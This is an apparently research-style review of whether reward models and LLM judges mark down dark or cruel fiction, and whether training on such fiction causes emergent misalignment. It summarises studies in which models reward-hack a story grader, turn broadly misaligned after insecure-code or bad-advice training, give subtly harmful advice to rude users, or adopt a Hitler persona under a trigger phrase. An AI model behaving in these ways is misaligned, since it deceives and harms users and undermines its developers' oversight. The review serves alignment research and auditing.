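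The closest evidence comes from role-play, where a language model speaks as a fictional character and another model grades the performance. Studies of refusals, very short moral tales and reviews of research papers are further from fiction. Much of this evidence suggests that graders give lower scores to content they disapprove of, but almost all of the studies varied something else along with the moral content.

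### Giving the same character worse morals

For *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), Jun, Choi and colleagues wrote profiles of 211 characters, about half of them from well-known films, dramas and animations and the rest invented. GPT-4o classified 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. Five language models then played the characters in interviews and three-character scenes, and GPT-4o graded the results.

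All five models scored lower with immoral characters. The gap was 0.20 to 0.35 points in the interviews and 5.89 to 9.22 points in the scenes, which are scored on a different scale. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, averaged 44.82 in scenes with at most one immoral character and 35.60 in scenes with two or three.

The marking scheme may explain some of the gap in the interviews. The interview score averages five criteria, including "toxicity control", on which a foul-mouthed villain presumably loses points for staying in character. A loss of 1.75 points on that criterion alone would produce the largest gap. The scenes had no such criterion. GPT-4o graded them on how human the characters seemed, how faithful they were to their profiles and how good the storyline was.

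Jun and colleagues also rewrote the profiles to make moral characters immoral and immoral characters moral. Qwen3-235B's scene score fell by 22.17 points after the first change but rose by only 3.47 after the second. A simple explanation is that rewriting damages a profile in either direction. If immorality lowers the score by M points and rewriting lowers it by R, the first change lowers it by M + R and the second raises it by M − R. M is then about 12.8 and R about 9.4, so immorality still has a large effect. Reversing only a character's motivations, or only its morality or goals, produced roughly half the effect of the full rewrite.

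This experiment comes close to testing whether graders mark writing down for moral reasons, but the models wrote new dialogue for each profile. So GPT-4o may have marked the villains down for being villains, or the models may have written them badly.

Jun and colleagues helped to separate the two explanations by testing a language model before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on preference pairs. The gap in scene scores between moral and immoral characters was 4.53 points before training and 7.63 after. If GPT-4o took the same amount off immoral characters both times, the extra 3.10 points came from the writing. Faithfulness to the character profile barely changed for moral characters, but fell from 13.44 to 7.01 for immoral ones.

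That result also suggests that something in the preference pairs taught the model to write villains less faithfully. The cause may have been a penalty on dark fiction, or the model may have learned a general politeness from pairs unrelated to fiction.

Two further findings suggest that the writing really is worse. Jun and colleagues report that human raters' scores showed the same trend as GPT-4o's. They also found that a generation method that strengthens the parts of a profile the model tends to suppress narrowed the gap without lowering moral characters' scores. If the judge were penalizing villainy itself, it should have given these more villainous characters lower scores.

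### Paragons and villains in Moral RolePlay

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of leading models on a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. It has 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. The paragons include Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*, and the villains include Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

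| Moral level | Mean fidelity | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | – |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Scores drop most when characters become selfish, before they become malicious. If a grader mainly penalized cruelty, the largest drop would more likely come at the last step.

An LLM produced the scores by listing every inconsistency between the performance and the character's profile and rating each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The formula is:

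S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severity ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. Suppose a villain speaks six times and the rater finds two lapses, rated 3 and 2. The score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1. If the rater also objects to one insult as slightly excessive and rates it 1, the score falls to 2.6.

The whole gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, or a little more than one severity point per character. Slight distaste in the rater or slightly worse acting could produce that. So could speaking time, because a character who speaks four fewer times loses 0.60. Yi and colleagues don't report speaking turns by moral level.

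They attribute the decline to the models' safety training, which they think suppresses deceit and selfishness even in fiction. But they don't name the LLM that rated the performances, and neither the main text nor the appendix compares its ratings with human ones. The appendix does show that the decline persists when the instructions address the model as the character instead of as an actor, and when the model reasons before it writes. These checks changed how the models wrote but not how the performances were rated, so they can't rule out a biased rater.

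The differences between models are more informative. Qwen3-Max's score dropped by 0.65 from flawed-but-good characters to egoists, while DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode dropped by 0.24, the smallest drop Yi and colleagues list. If the rater marked every model's egoists down by the same amount for moral reasons, and no model wrote egoists better than flawed-but-good characters, that penalty was at most about 0.24. The rest of the average 0.43 drop, at least about 0.19, would then come from the writing.

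The rater's published comments also read like complaints about craft. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a confrontation between two scheming fantasy villains as a shouting match. The rater took points off because one villain gave away a secret too easily and snarled when she should have stayed controlled. Fixing those faults would have made her more cunning. This is only one scene, though, and a rater can cite craft to justify a deduction it would have made anyway.

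The figures for individual traits don't fit moral disapproval neatly either. Negative traits had the highest average deduction, at 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones. But the average was 3.43 for loyal paragons and 3.33 for cruel villains. The average deduction for the violent Francis Begbie of *Trainspotting* was only 1.29.

Yi and colleagues could easily run a further test by giving the same rater the dialogue from the original books. If George R. R. Martin's lines for Joffrey also scored well below Victor Hugo's for Valjean, the models' acting couldn't be the cause of the gap.

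### Short tales of right and wrong

Both role-play studies used LLM judges. The nearest evidence on dedicated reward models is *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), which tested five well-regarded reward models on 1,000 pairs of very short narratives. In one pair, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush. In the first version, he buys a new one, brushes his teeth at work and gets a compliment from a colleague. In the second, he uses his partner's toothbrush, and she finds out and throws him out.

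The reward models preferred the version that follows the social norm in 88% to 95% of pairs, although the prompt never mentioned the norm. This shows a moral preference in text that resembles fiction, but it doesn't establish a disapproval penalty. The two versions also differ in how things turn out for Jerry, so a grader that favors happy endings would make the same choices. Nobody checked that the two versions were equally well written. The prompt also gave only Jerry's situation and his wish to brush his teeth, so a version in which he behaves decently fits it at least as well as one in which he doesn't.

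The percentages also don't measure how strong the preference is. If two versions were otherwise equal, a reward model that took 0.01 points off the norm-breaking one would score the other higher every time, but such a small penalty would hardly affect training.

Another of their tests suggests that a model's apparent moral preferences depend largely on the prompt. It used pairs of actions, one morally acceptable and one not. When the prompt asked whether "the following action" was acceptable and the response simply described an action, the 70-billion-parameter model INF-ORM-70B scored the acceptable action higher in 39.4% of pairs. When the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action, it did so in 99.6%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not try asking for an *unacceptable* action, which would have been the most useful prompt for dark fiction.

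The same reward models often did not mark down some other objectionable content. When scoring possible continuations of a sentence, all five tended to rate gender stereotypes above continuations that contradicted them. ArmoRM-8B chose the stereotype in about two-thirds of the pairs. For religion, all five tended to rate the contradicting continuations higher. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

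Of the five models, InternLM2-7B behaved most like a grader that would severely penalise objectionable fiction. Each pair offered a coherent but stereotyped continuation and an irrelevant one, such as a remark about a bruised knee after a sentence introducing a Hispanic professor. InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of these pairs, while the other four models preferred the coherent one in 87% to 95%. A grader with the same preference might score a pointless scene above a well-written but offensive one. Across 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes most strongly also tended to favour coherent text less (a rank correlation of 0.63).

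However, InternLM2-7B also slightly preferred irrelevant sentences to *anti*-stereotypical ones, so moral content was only part of the reason. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, the model chose the coherent stereotype in about 87% of pairs. Clearly asking for a cruel story might have a similar effect, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test such stories.

### Refusals on moral grounds

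A grader can also act on moral disapproval by rewarding a model for declining to write something. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared human and LLM verdicts on refusals in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. Pasch used 49,938 single-exchange comparisons and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge them as well. In an earlier study, he had trained a classifier that was right 88% of the time at distinguishing ethical refusals, which cite harm or impropriety, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as having no live data.

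The lower half of the table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely a response was to win than an ordinary answer. Pasch adjusted these figures for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of the opposing response.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals that won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals that won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Effect of an ethical refusal | −32.2 | −11.5 | −23.2 |
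| Effect of a technical refusal | −20.0 | −19.8 | −29.4 |

The jump from 8% to 31% exaggerates the difference, because users declared far more ties than the judges did. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with users (51%). Ties also affect the adjusted figures, but those figures allow a comparison between the two kinds of refusal. Users marked ethical refusals down 12.2 points more than technical ones, whereas GPT-4o marked them down 8.3 points less and Llama 6.2 points less. GPT-4o and users marked technical refusals down by nearly the same amount. Llama marked those down more than users did, so its leniency applied only to ethical refusals.

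None of this shows that a judge would prefer the mild story B to the cruel story A, since both are real attempts at the brief. Pasch's tables also pool every kind of prompt, and a refusal may well be the better answer to a request for help with a crime. But if a judge gives refusals similar credit when someone asks for a story about a cruel landlord, training will make refusals more common than users want.

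The judges didn't give this credit to moralising in general. When a response answered the request but added an ethical disclaimer, GPT-4o marked it down by 4.9 points, close to the users' 6.3, and Llama marked it down by 10.6. This is some reason to doubt that such judges would reward a dark story for ending with a sentence of condemnation.

Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

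### Gloomy subjects and human authors

A grader might mark writing down for a gloomy tone rather than for immoral conduct. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found something similar in peer review, where LLM reviewers rated research on subjects such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks lower than expert human reviewers did. As negative keywords became more frequent, the LLM reviewers' scores fell for papers written by people but rose for papers written by language models. The model-written papers stayed positive in tone however many negative words they contained.

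Research papers differ greatly from fiction, but the result suggests that dark stories may score low because of their tone rather than their morality. The landlord's insults might lower the score less in a brisk, cheerful voice than in a bleak one, even though they would be just as cruel. A test that compared only bleak cruel stories with cheerful kind ones could not separate the effect of tone from that of morality.

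Whether a person or a language model wrote a story can cause similar confusion. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on stories of both kinds. The judge's scores differed significantly from the raters' scores on all 11 qualities. The judge gave every model-written story full marks for originality and several other qualities. It gave human stories lower and more variable marks, although it didn't know who had written them. If an auditor compared disturbing published fiction with gentle model-written stories, the published fiction could therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to its content. The role-play studies avoid this problem because language models wrote all the performances they compared.

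### What a story reward model encourages

Training a language model on a reward model for many steps can reveal preferences in the reward model that are not visible in a single comparison. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps to write stories that scored well with a *LitBench* reward model trained on readers' votes on Reddit. The reward kept rising, but the stories' score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

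The researchers then tried a remedy called Dynalize. Every five steps, a second language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories with their scores and looks for faults that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new fault to a list each time, and a third model checks every new story against the list. The training reward becomes:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed faults in the story

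With these penalties, the creative-writing benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. GLM 5.2 also judged the benchmark, so the improvement may partly reflect its scoring preferences.

The first fault that GLM 5.2 listed was circular, pseudo-profound dialogue. In its example, one character wants to die, hears that he is already dead and then learns that this is his penance. A reward model that favours such lines may be scoring grimness as depth. If so, it would overrate some dark writing rather than mark it down for moral reasons. But the fault isn't specific to dark writing, since cheerful dialogue can also be circular and pseudo-profound.

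Several of the other 14 faults are moral comforts:

- A villain or sceptic abandons his position within a single scene, often in tears after a short speech.
- A guilty character learns that the harm he did secretly saved many more lives.
- The story continues for several paragraphs after its ending to restate its feelings.

If GLM 5.2 was right about these, the reward model seems to score stories higher when wrongdoing is quickly forgiven. It might not penalise a story about a landlord who is cruel for nine pages if his daughter converts him on the tenth. This preference would harm the ironic version of the landlord story as much as an ordinary penalty would.

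These faults are weaker evidence than measured score differences. GLM 5.2 was told to find tricks in high-scoring stories, and nobody added a sudden conversion to an otherwise unchanged story to see whether its score rose. Reddit's voters may also enjoy stories of redemption, in which case the reward model is predicting their taste correctly.

### How much of a penalty the evidence supports

A grader can mark a story down for cruelty and still favour stereotypes or pompous gloom. Most reward models start as language models, which may favour familiar text, including stereotypes, before preference labels train them to respond to cruelty. A story about a landlord might therefore lose points for its insults and gain some for a tenant who is a stereotype of a helpless old person. So the findings that point the other way do not refute a penalty for moral disapproval, but the preferences they show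 make it harder to see in a total score.

The evidence that graders have a moral preference is strongest when the brief is neutral. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results make it likely that a typical scalar reward model will favour the better-behaved character when the brief doesn't ask for a bad one. That preference isn't obviously a mistake, since many readers might share it.

Story A differs because its brief asks for cruelty. The evidence for this kind of case comes from LLM judges grading role-play, where villains' lower scores seem to be due in good part to weaker writing. A moral penalty could explain anywhere from none to most of the gap. The best evidence that training signals disfavour villains is that one model played them less faithfully after preference training, but this was a single before-and-after comparison. There is no comparable evidence either way for generative reward models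 built to judge stories, and companies' private graders may differ from all of these.

The evidence that graders penalize cruelty is too weak to show how many points a developer should add to cruel stories to correct for it. Suppose a cruel story deserves 1.0 for craft, a story without cruelty deserves 1.3, and the grader's real penalty for cruelty is 0.3, so the cruel story scores 0.7. If the developer assumes the penalty is 1.2 and adds that back, the cruel story rises to 1.9 and beats the better story by 0.6. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write cruel stories even when they are worse, including for people who never asked for one.

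## Whether rewarding cruel fiction makes a model behave worse

A developer could agree that story A is better and still want to mark it down. Rewarding a convincing portrayal of a cruel landlord teaches a language model to write cruel landlords, and it may also make the model more callous when a user asks about a medicine or a debt. If so, the harm to those other users could easily outweigh the value of some good dark fiction, and it would justify a strict rule however good the writing is (see "The view that the score should follow rules on what the model may write").

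The worry is plausible because a language model learns to imitate the authors and characters in a vast amount of text before it is trained as an assistant, and the assistant uses the same internal machinery. Training can't mark a change as being for fiction only. It could raise the landlord's score by making the model better at writing contempt or by making it more contemptuous in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on a narrow harmful task, but that misbehaving everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. That result comes from training on harmful data, though, and it isn't obvious that a cruel story written on request counts as harmful.

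### The same insecure code, with and without a request

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

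Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The models in this control did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains why the assistant would write insecure code without being malicious. A cruel landlord character written at a user's request looks more like this control than like the original experiment.

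A later test found that the control data could also produce some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the same data, then wrapped ordinary questions in wording that resembled the training requests. With this wording, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%. Without it, GPT-4.1 almost never gave misaligned answers. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions.

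If fiction works the same way, a model trained to write cruel fiction on request might behave well in ordinary chat but badly when a prompt looks like a writing brief. A novelist who asks mid-draft whether two medicines are safe together would then be more likely to get a harmful answer than someone who asks in a new conversation.

### What changes inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that often correspond to recognisable themes. From 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice and amplified each one. Ten had a strong effect on misbehaviour. Turning up the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", made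 an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made misaligned models behave better.

The same OpenAI project has the most relevant result for reward models. The researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers in areas such as health and car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned, even though the graders supplied only a score. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona. However, this differs from rewarding a villain that a user requested, because the graders rewarded bad answers to people who presumably wanted good ones.

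Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a simpler way to look for such a change. Researchers run a model under opposed instructions and subtract its average internal activity in one condition from the other:

v = average activity when told to be evil − average activity when told to be helpful

*Steering at the Source* (2026) lists instructions of this kind, one telling the assistant to show malice and its counterpart telling it to promote human wellbeing. A developer could measure how far training on dark fiction moves a model along v:

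shift = (activity after training − activity before) · v / |v|

A large shift along a persona vector for evil would be a warning, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant had become worse. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) includes prompts for the model to be an evil assistant and then write a short piece of fiction about someone who responds to betrayal with malice. A vector built from such texts mixes the storyteller's malice with the character's. The model's activation along that vector might therefore rise because the model had become better at writing villains, so the developer would still have to test how it treats users.

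Researchers disagree about whether a change of persona explains emergent misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on data written in a bad character's manner causes stronger and more transferable misalignment than training on incorrect advice. This supports the worry about fiction, although the paper's evidence from persona vectors is only correlational. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation (the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73). If they are right, cruel fiction should mainly affect answers to prompts that resemble requests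 for cruel fiction.

### Experiments that train on stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is the closest test of this worry. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories, each paired with a user's request for the story. In most of the stories, one person asks another for help with an everyday problem and gets good advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude, and the helper gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

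The researchers then had another language model play a user seeking advice on topics such as medicine and home safety. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. Training on fiction can therefore change how a model treats users, even when only 1.7% of the stories are harmful.

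A character's unspoken attitudes can also transfer to the model. In another experiment with a different model, Kimi-K2.6, the helper in the stories always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the helper's body language hinted at either enjoyment or dislike of the work. Offered a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, the model picked the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories hinting at enjoyment, 16% after stories hinting at dislike, and 43% after neutral stories.

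This is strong evidence that stories can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that a story like the landlord's would. The requests never mentioned the helper's sabotage, so the model learned to add harmful behaviour that nobody had asked for, as in the original insecure-code experiment. The obvious control would have paired the same 100 stories with requests for a helper who takes revenge. The stories also lacked a clear plot, and the researchers didn't intend them to resemble ordinary fiction.

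Who misbehaves in the story also matters. The researchers trained models on two sets of stories at once, one with helpful characters who had a harmless quirk and one with dismissive characters who had a different quirk. The assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When an instruction told the assistant to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had learned both quirks and associated each with a type of character.

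The landlord sneers at everyone and helps nobody, so he should have less influence on a polite assistant than a charming adviser who quietly ruins a client. A grader that penalises visible nastiness would therefore mark down the less influential character, and it might miss the adviser because his dialogue contains nothing offensive.

### Villains on the web and in role-play

If depictions of villainy were harmful in themselves, training on existing text about villains should also make a model behave worse. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found internal components that cause misalignment, then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those components most. The results included descriptions of villains on fan sites, dark role-play, first-person accounts of abuse,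 and a lot of sarcastic political writing.

Training on this human-written material did not reliably cause misalignment. Even after the researchers tidied the documents and matched them with suitable requests, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, from a model whose answers were incoherent 32.08% of the time. They then had GPT-4o-mini write a new request and response using each document as a seed. Training on those pairs produced misaligned answers up to 10.83% of the time, with only 5% of answers incoherent. For Gemma 3, one of the models, the highest rate was 10.42%, compared with 3.96% for pairs seeded from random documents at the same training settings, so the villainous content accounted for much of the effect.

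Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-generated wording made the difference. In either case, their reassuring result about human-written text doesn't carry over well to reward training, because there the language model writes the text itself in reply to a request. But the new question-and-answer pairs may not have been stories, and the researchers chose the underlying documents partly for how misaligned they were.

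The LessWrong post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes an informal test of a model trained on an existing fiction dataset. It reports that in many of the supposedly misaligned answers, the model had answered a serious question in the style of fiction, and the LLM judge had counted that style as malice. A revised judging prompt discounted answers that drifted into a story without addressing the question, and the post concludes that the fiction data caused only "trace amounts" of misalignment on certain kinds of question.

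Judges may make a similar mistake with coarse language. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, another informal experiment, found that models grading profane answers marked them down even when told to ignore tone. Such a judge would exaggerate the harm from training on profane comedy. Training on profanity did produce a misaligned persona, though it differed from the one that insecure code produces. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* found misalignment after training on crude but otherwise harmless answers. Neither dataset consisted of stories or jokes that a user had requested.

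Training models to role-play can make them less safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) trained 95 models, each to play one character. Their average role-playing score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while their average safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 98.46 to 74.78. The risk varied with the character's traits. But the averages cover all 95 characters, so this kind of training may weaken refusals even when the character is kind. Showing that cruelty was responsible would require comparing models trained to play cruel characters with models given the same amount of training to play kind ones.

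### Telling the model that it was asked

Some researchers now use the framing control as a remedy, called inoculation prompting. They add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

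Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions worked better if they strongly drew out the behaviour before training. If this applies to fiction, a brief that plainly asks for a vicious landlord should protect the model better than a vague request for "something edgy", because it explains more of the cruelty.

Anthropic has tried the method in reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its researchers reported a 75% to 90% reduction in the misalignment that results when a model learns to cheat on its tasks. This setup is closer to training on a reward model's scores than most of the evidence here, but cheating on tasks is still very different from writing a villain.

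Inoculation can also hide a problem. In an experiment that resembles villain role-play, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Asked its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly stopped this. But when the researchers gave the trained model the same instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and in some training runs "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised it to 90%.

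An instruction that asked for the kind of answer a well-known person of the twentieth century might have given worked better. It describes the training answers much more accurately. The Hitler persona disappeared in every run and came back only under very similar instructions. Two instructions are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, but the result fits the idea that an accurate instruction contains the behaviour better than a loose one.

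Framing also matters when no training takes place. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful answers in the prompt and found that misalignment spread when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. Some models were more susceptible than others.

### A grader that reads the brief

A grader can penalise all cruelty or only cruelty that the brief didn't ask for. Either way, it penalises a model that insults a user who wanted a cover letter, or a landlord story that breaks off to insult a reader who didn't want that. The two approaches differ only on cruelty the user requested, so the broader penalty prevents extra harm only if rewarding requested cruelty makes the model cruel where nobody asked for it.

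The best evidence on that point is the insecure-code control, where the spread of bad behaviour was close to zero on ordinary prompts and between 0.3% and 7.1% on prompts that resembled the training data. Although this evidence is about code rather than fiction, it supports using the grader that reads the brief, particularly if the developer also tests the model in conversations that mix fiction with real questions.

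This grader has to read briefs accurately. Suppose 5% of the stories it rewards are cruel, and in a third of those it wrongly decided the user wanted cruelty. Unrequested cruelty then makes up 1.7% of the rewarded stories, the same share as in *Story Imprinting*. The comparison is rough, because that paper's 100 stories all showed a helper betraying someone, and the model copied them directly instead of learning from scores. *Story Imprinting* also found much weaker transfer in a base model, one without assistant training, when the stories were diluted with other text. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a small error rate is harmless.

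Repairing the model afterwards may take little data but leave some misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress, on their tests, the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 on a similar model and still found misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the coding tasks. Adding examples of good behavior beforehand may not help much. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models given extra examples of well-behaved AI early in training were as susceptible to emergent misalignment as the others.

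### The risk of teaching that depiction is endorsement

Penalising all cruel fiction could have its own side effects. The penalty teaches a model that writing a cruel character is itself cruel. The model might then soften a historical account of a massacre, or treat a user who describes her own abuse as though she were promoting it. It would also keep playing villains badly, a weakness already seen in the role-play studies ("Whether current graders mark writing down for moral reasons").

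The confusion might make the original problem worse. A model can voice a villain safely only if it keeps the villain's attitudes separate from the assistant's. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training damages a model's capacity to tell characters apart and keep each one coherent. Its experiments used insecure code and did not penalise fiction. But if the proposal is right, practice at playing a convincing villain and then returning to normal might strengthen the model's capacity to keep characters separate.

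An inconsistent penalty for cruelty may be the riskiest kind. A grader that always marks cruelty down rarely rewards it, so the model has little cruelty to generalise from. But if the grader sometimes rewards an especially gripping villain, the model learns to produce something that the rest of its training treats as forbidden. In Anthropic's experiments, learning to cheat led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere when the prompt said cheating was allowed.

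## How audits can detect a penalty for moral content

To avoid an inconsistent penalty for cruelty, a developer has to find it before training a language model on the scores. As the opening example showed, comparing the scores of two different stories won't reveal it.

Researchers have built several tools to find out what a reward model rewards. Nearly all published results come from chatbot answers or single words, so an auditor would have to adapt the tools to fiction.

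### Matched pairs and automated search

The most direct method is the matched-pair measure that the opening section used to derive the disapproval penalty. Wang and colleagues call it R(A), the average number of points a response gains from having attribute A. They also ask an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose between the two versions in each pair. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. An attribute counts as a bias only if the reward model favours it (R(A) above zero) and the judge disfavours it (J(A) below 0.5).

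The researchers automated the search for biases that nobody has thought of. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt and their scores, then proposes attributes that might explain the high scores. The system tests each proposal on rewritten pairs, keeps the most promising and generates variations on them. After five rounds, it tests the remaining attributes on new prompts, with rewrites by three different models.

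The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Following up on one candidate, the researchers tested the effect of invented details in answers about events that never happened. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred them in only about 16% of pairs.

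One of the 20 topics was short fiction written to a creative prompt. None of the 17 candidates came from it, but that doesn't show the reward model treats cruel stories fairly. The search is likely to propose an attribute only if some of the sampled responses have it. When the researchers planted biases to test the method, it worked best when the attribute appeared in a sizable share of responses but not nearly all of them. The samples came from ordinary chat models, which may rarely write anything cruel unless a prompt asks for it. The researchers also discouraged proposals that would require major changes to a response, which would include turning a villain into a kind man.

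### Disapproval that the judge shares

Because of the rule about the judge, the search can miss a penalty for moral content. Suppose the reward model scores the landlord story 1.2 higher when the landlord is kind. If the judge prefers the kind landlord in 70% of pairs, J is 0.7 and the search discards the attribute. If the judge prefers him in only 40%, the search reports a bias. The reward model applies the same penalty in both cases, and the search would miss even a larger penalty as long as J stayed above 0.5.

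The judge quite likely shares the reward model's disapproval, since developers train both on similar preference data, and LLM judges have proved more lenient than users towards refusals on moral grounds. Wang and colleagues use the judge as a cheap substitute for people. That works well for a bias such as triple spaces between words, which almost any reader would dislike. With dark fiction, the auditor also needs to check the judge's own preferences.

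An auditor can avoid the blind spot by naming cruelty as the attribute in advance and reporting R regardless of what the judge prefers. People who read dark fiction can then replace the judge.

An audit's results also depend on the choice of prompts. Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not across a broad mix of prompts. A reward model could similarly penalise cruelty for some kinds of writing prompt but not others, and an average over all prompts would hide this.

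### What rewriting does to a text

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of careful rewriting. It tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and converted the text into African American Language using fixed rules for grammar and spelling. Speakers of the variety had checked the grammar rules, and each rule produced acceptable results at least 91.4% of the time.

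The 17 reward models picked the preferred response 4 percentage points less often on average after the conversion, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the original responses higher than the converted ones, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03.

When Mire and colleagues instead used 2,365 pairs written by people, only six of the 17 models favoured mainstream English. The other 11 leaned towards African American Language, although the difference was not significant for two of them.

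One possible explanation is that reward models penalise rewritten text. The originals were in mainstream English in the first test and mostly in African American Language in the second, where people translated them into mainstream English. Most of the models therefore favoured the originals in both tests. The second test also used no prompts and a different kind of text, so rewriting may not fully explain the results.

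An audit of fiction could go wrong in the same way. If the auditor softens cruel stories, the mild versions may lose points for clumsy rewriting, which hides some of the penalty for cruelty. Adding cruelty to mild stories would exaggerate the penalty. The auditor should do both, and have fiction writers check the results as the speakers checked the grammar rules.

### Scoring every word

Exhaustive token search requires no rewriting. Christian and colleagues used it to score every token in each reward model's vocabulary. When they asked for the greatest thing ever, one model gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanities and words for rape and murder. Another model from the same developer gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was also near the bottom.

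To check whether people share such rankings, the researchers compared the models with a website where more than 12,000 users had ranked over 7,000 things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. "Human sexual activity" came 45th for people and 5,913th for the models. The website's users don't represent the general public, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of several thousand places. The researchers suspect that terms for identity groups appear too often in the rejected responses used for training, so the reward model learns to give the terms themselves low scores.

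Asking for the *worst* thing ever is more informative than asking for the greatest, because words such as "murderers" are bad answers to the "greatest" question anyway. Words with negative meanings tended to score higher under the "worst" question, so the models did respond to what the question asked for, which is mildly encouraging for briefs that ask for cruelty. A word that scores badly under both questions is more suspicious. In a search for low-scoring phrases of two or three tokens, "Jews" turned up under both. Code fragments also score badly under both, however, so the auditor would need to compare the word with other ordinary nouns.

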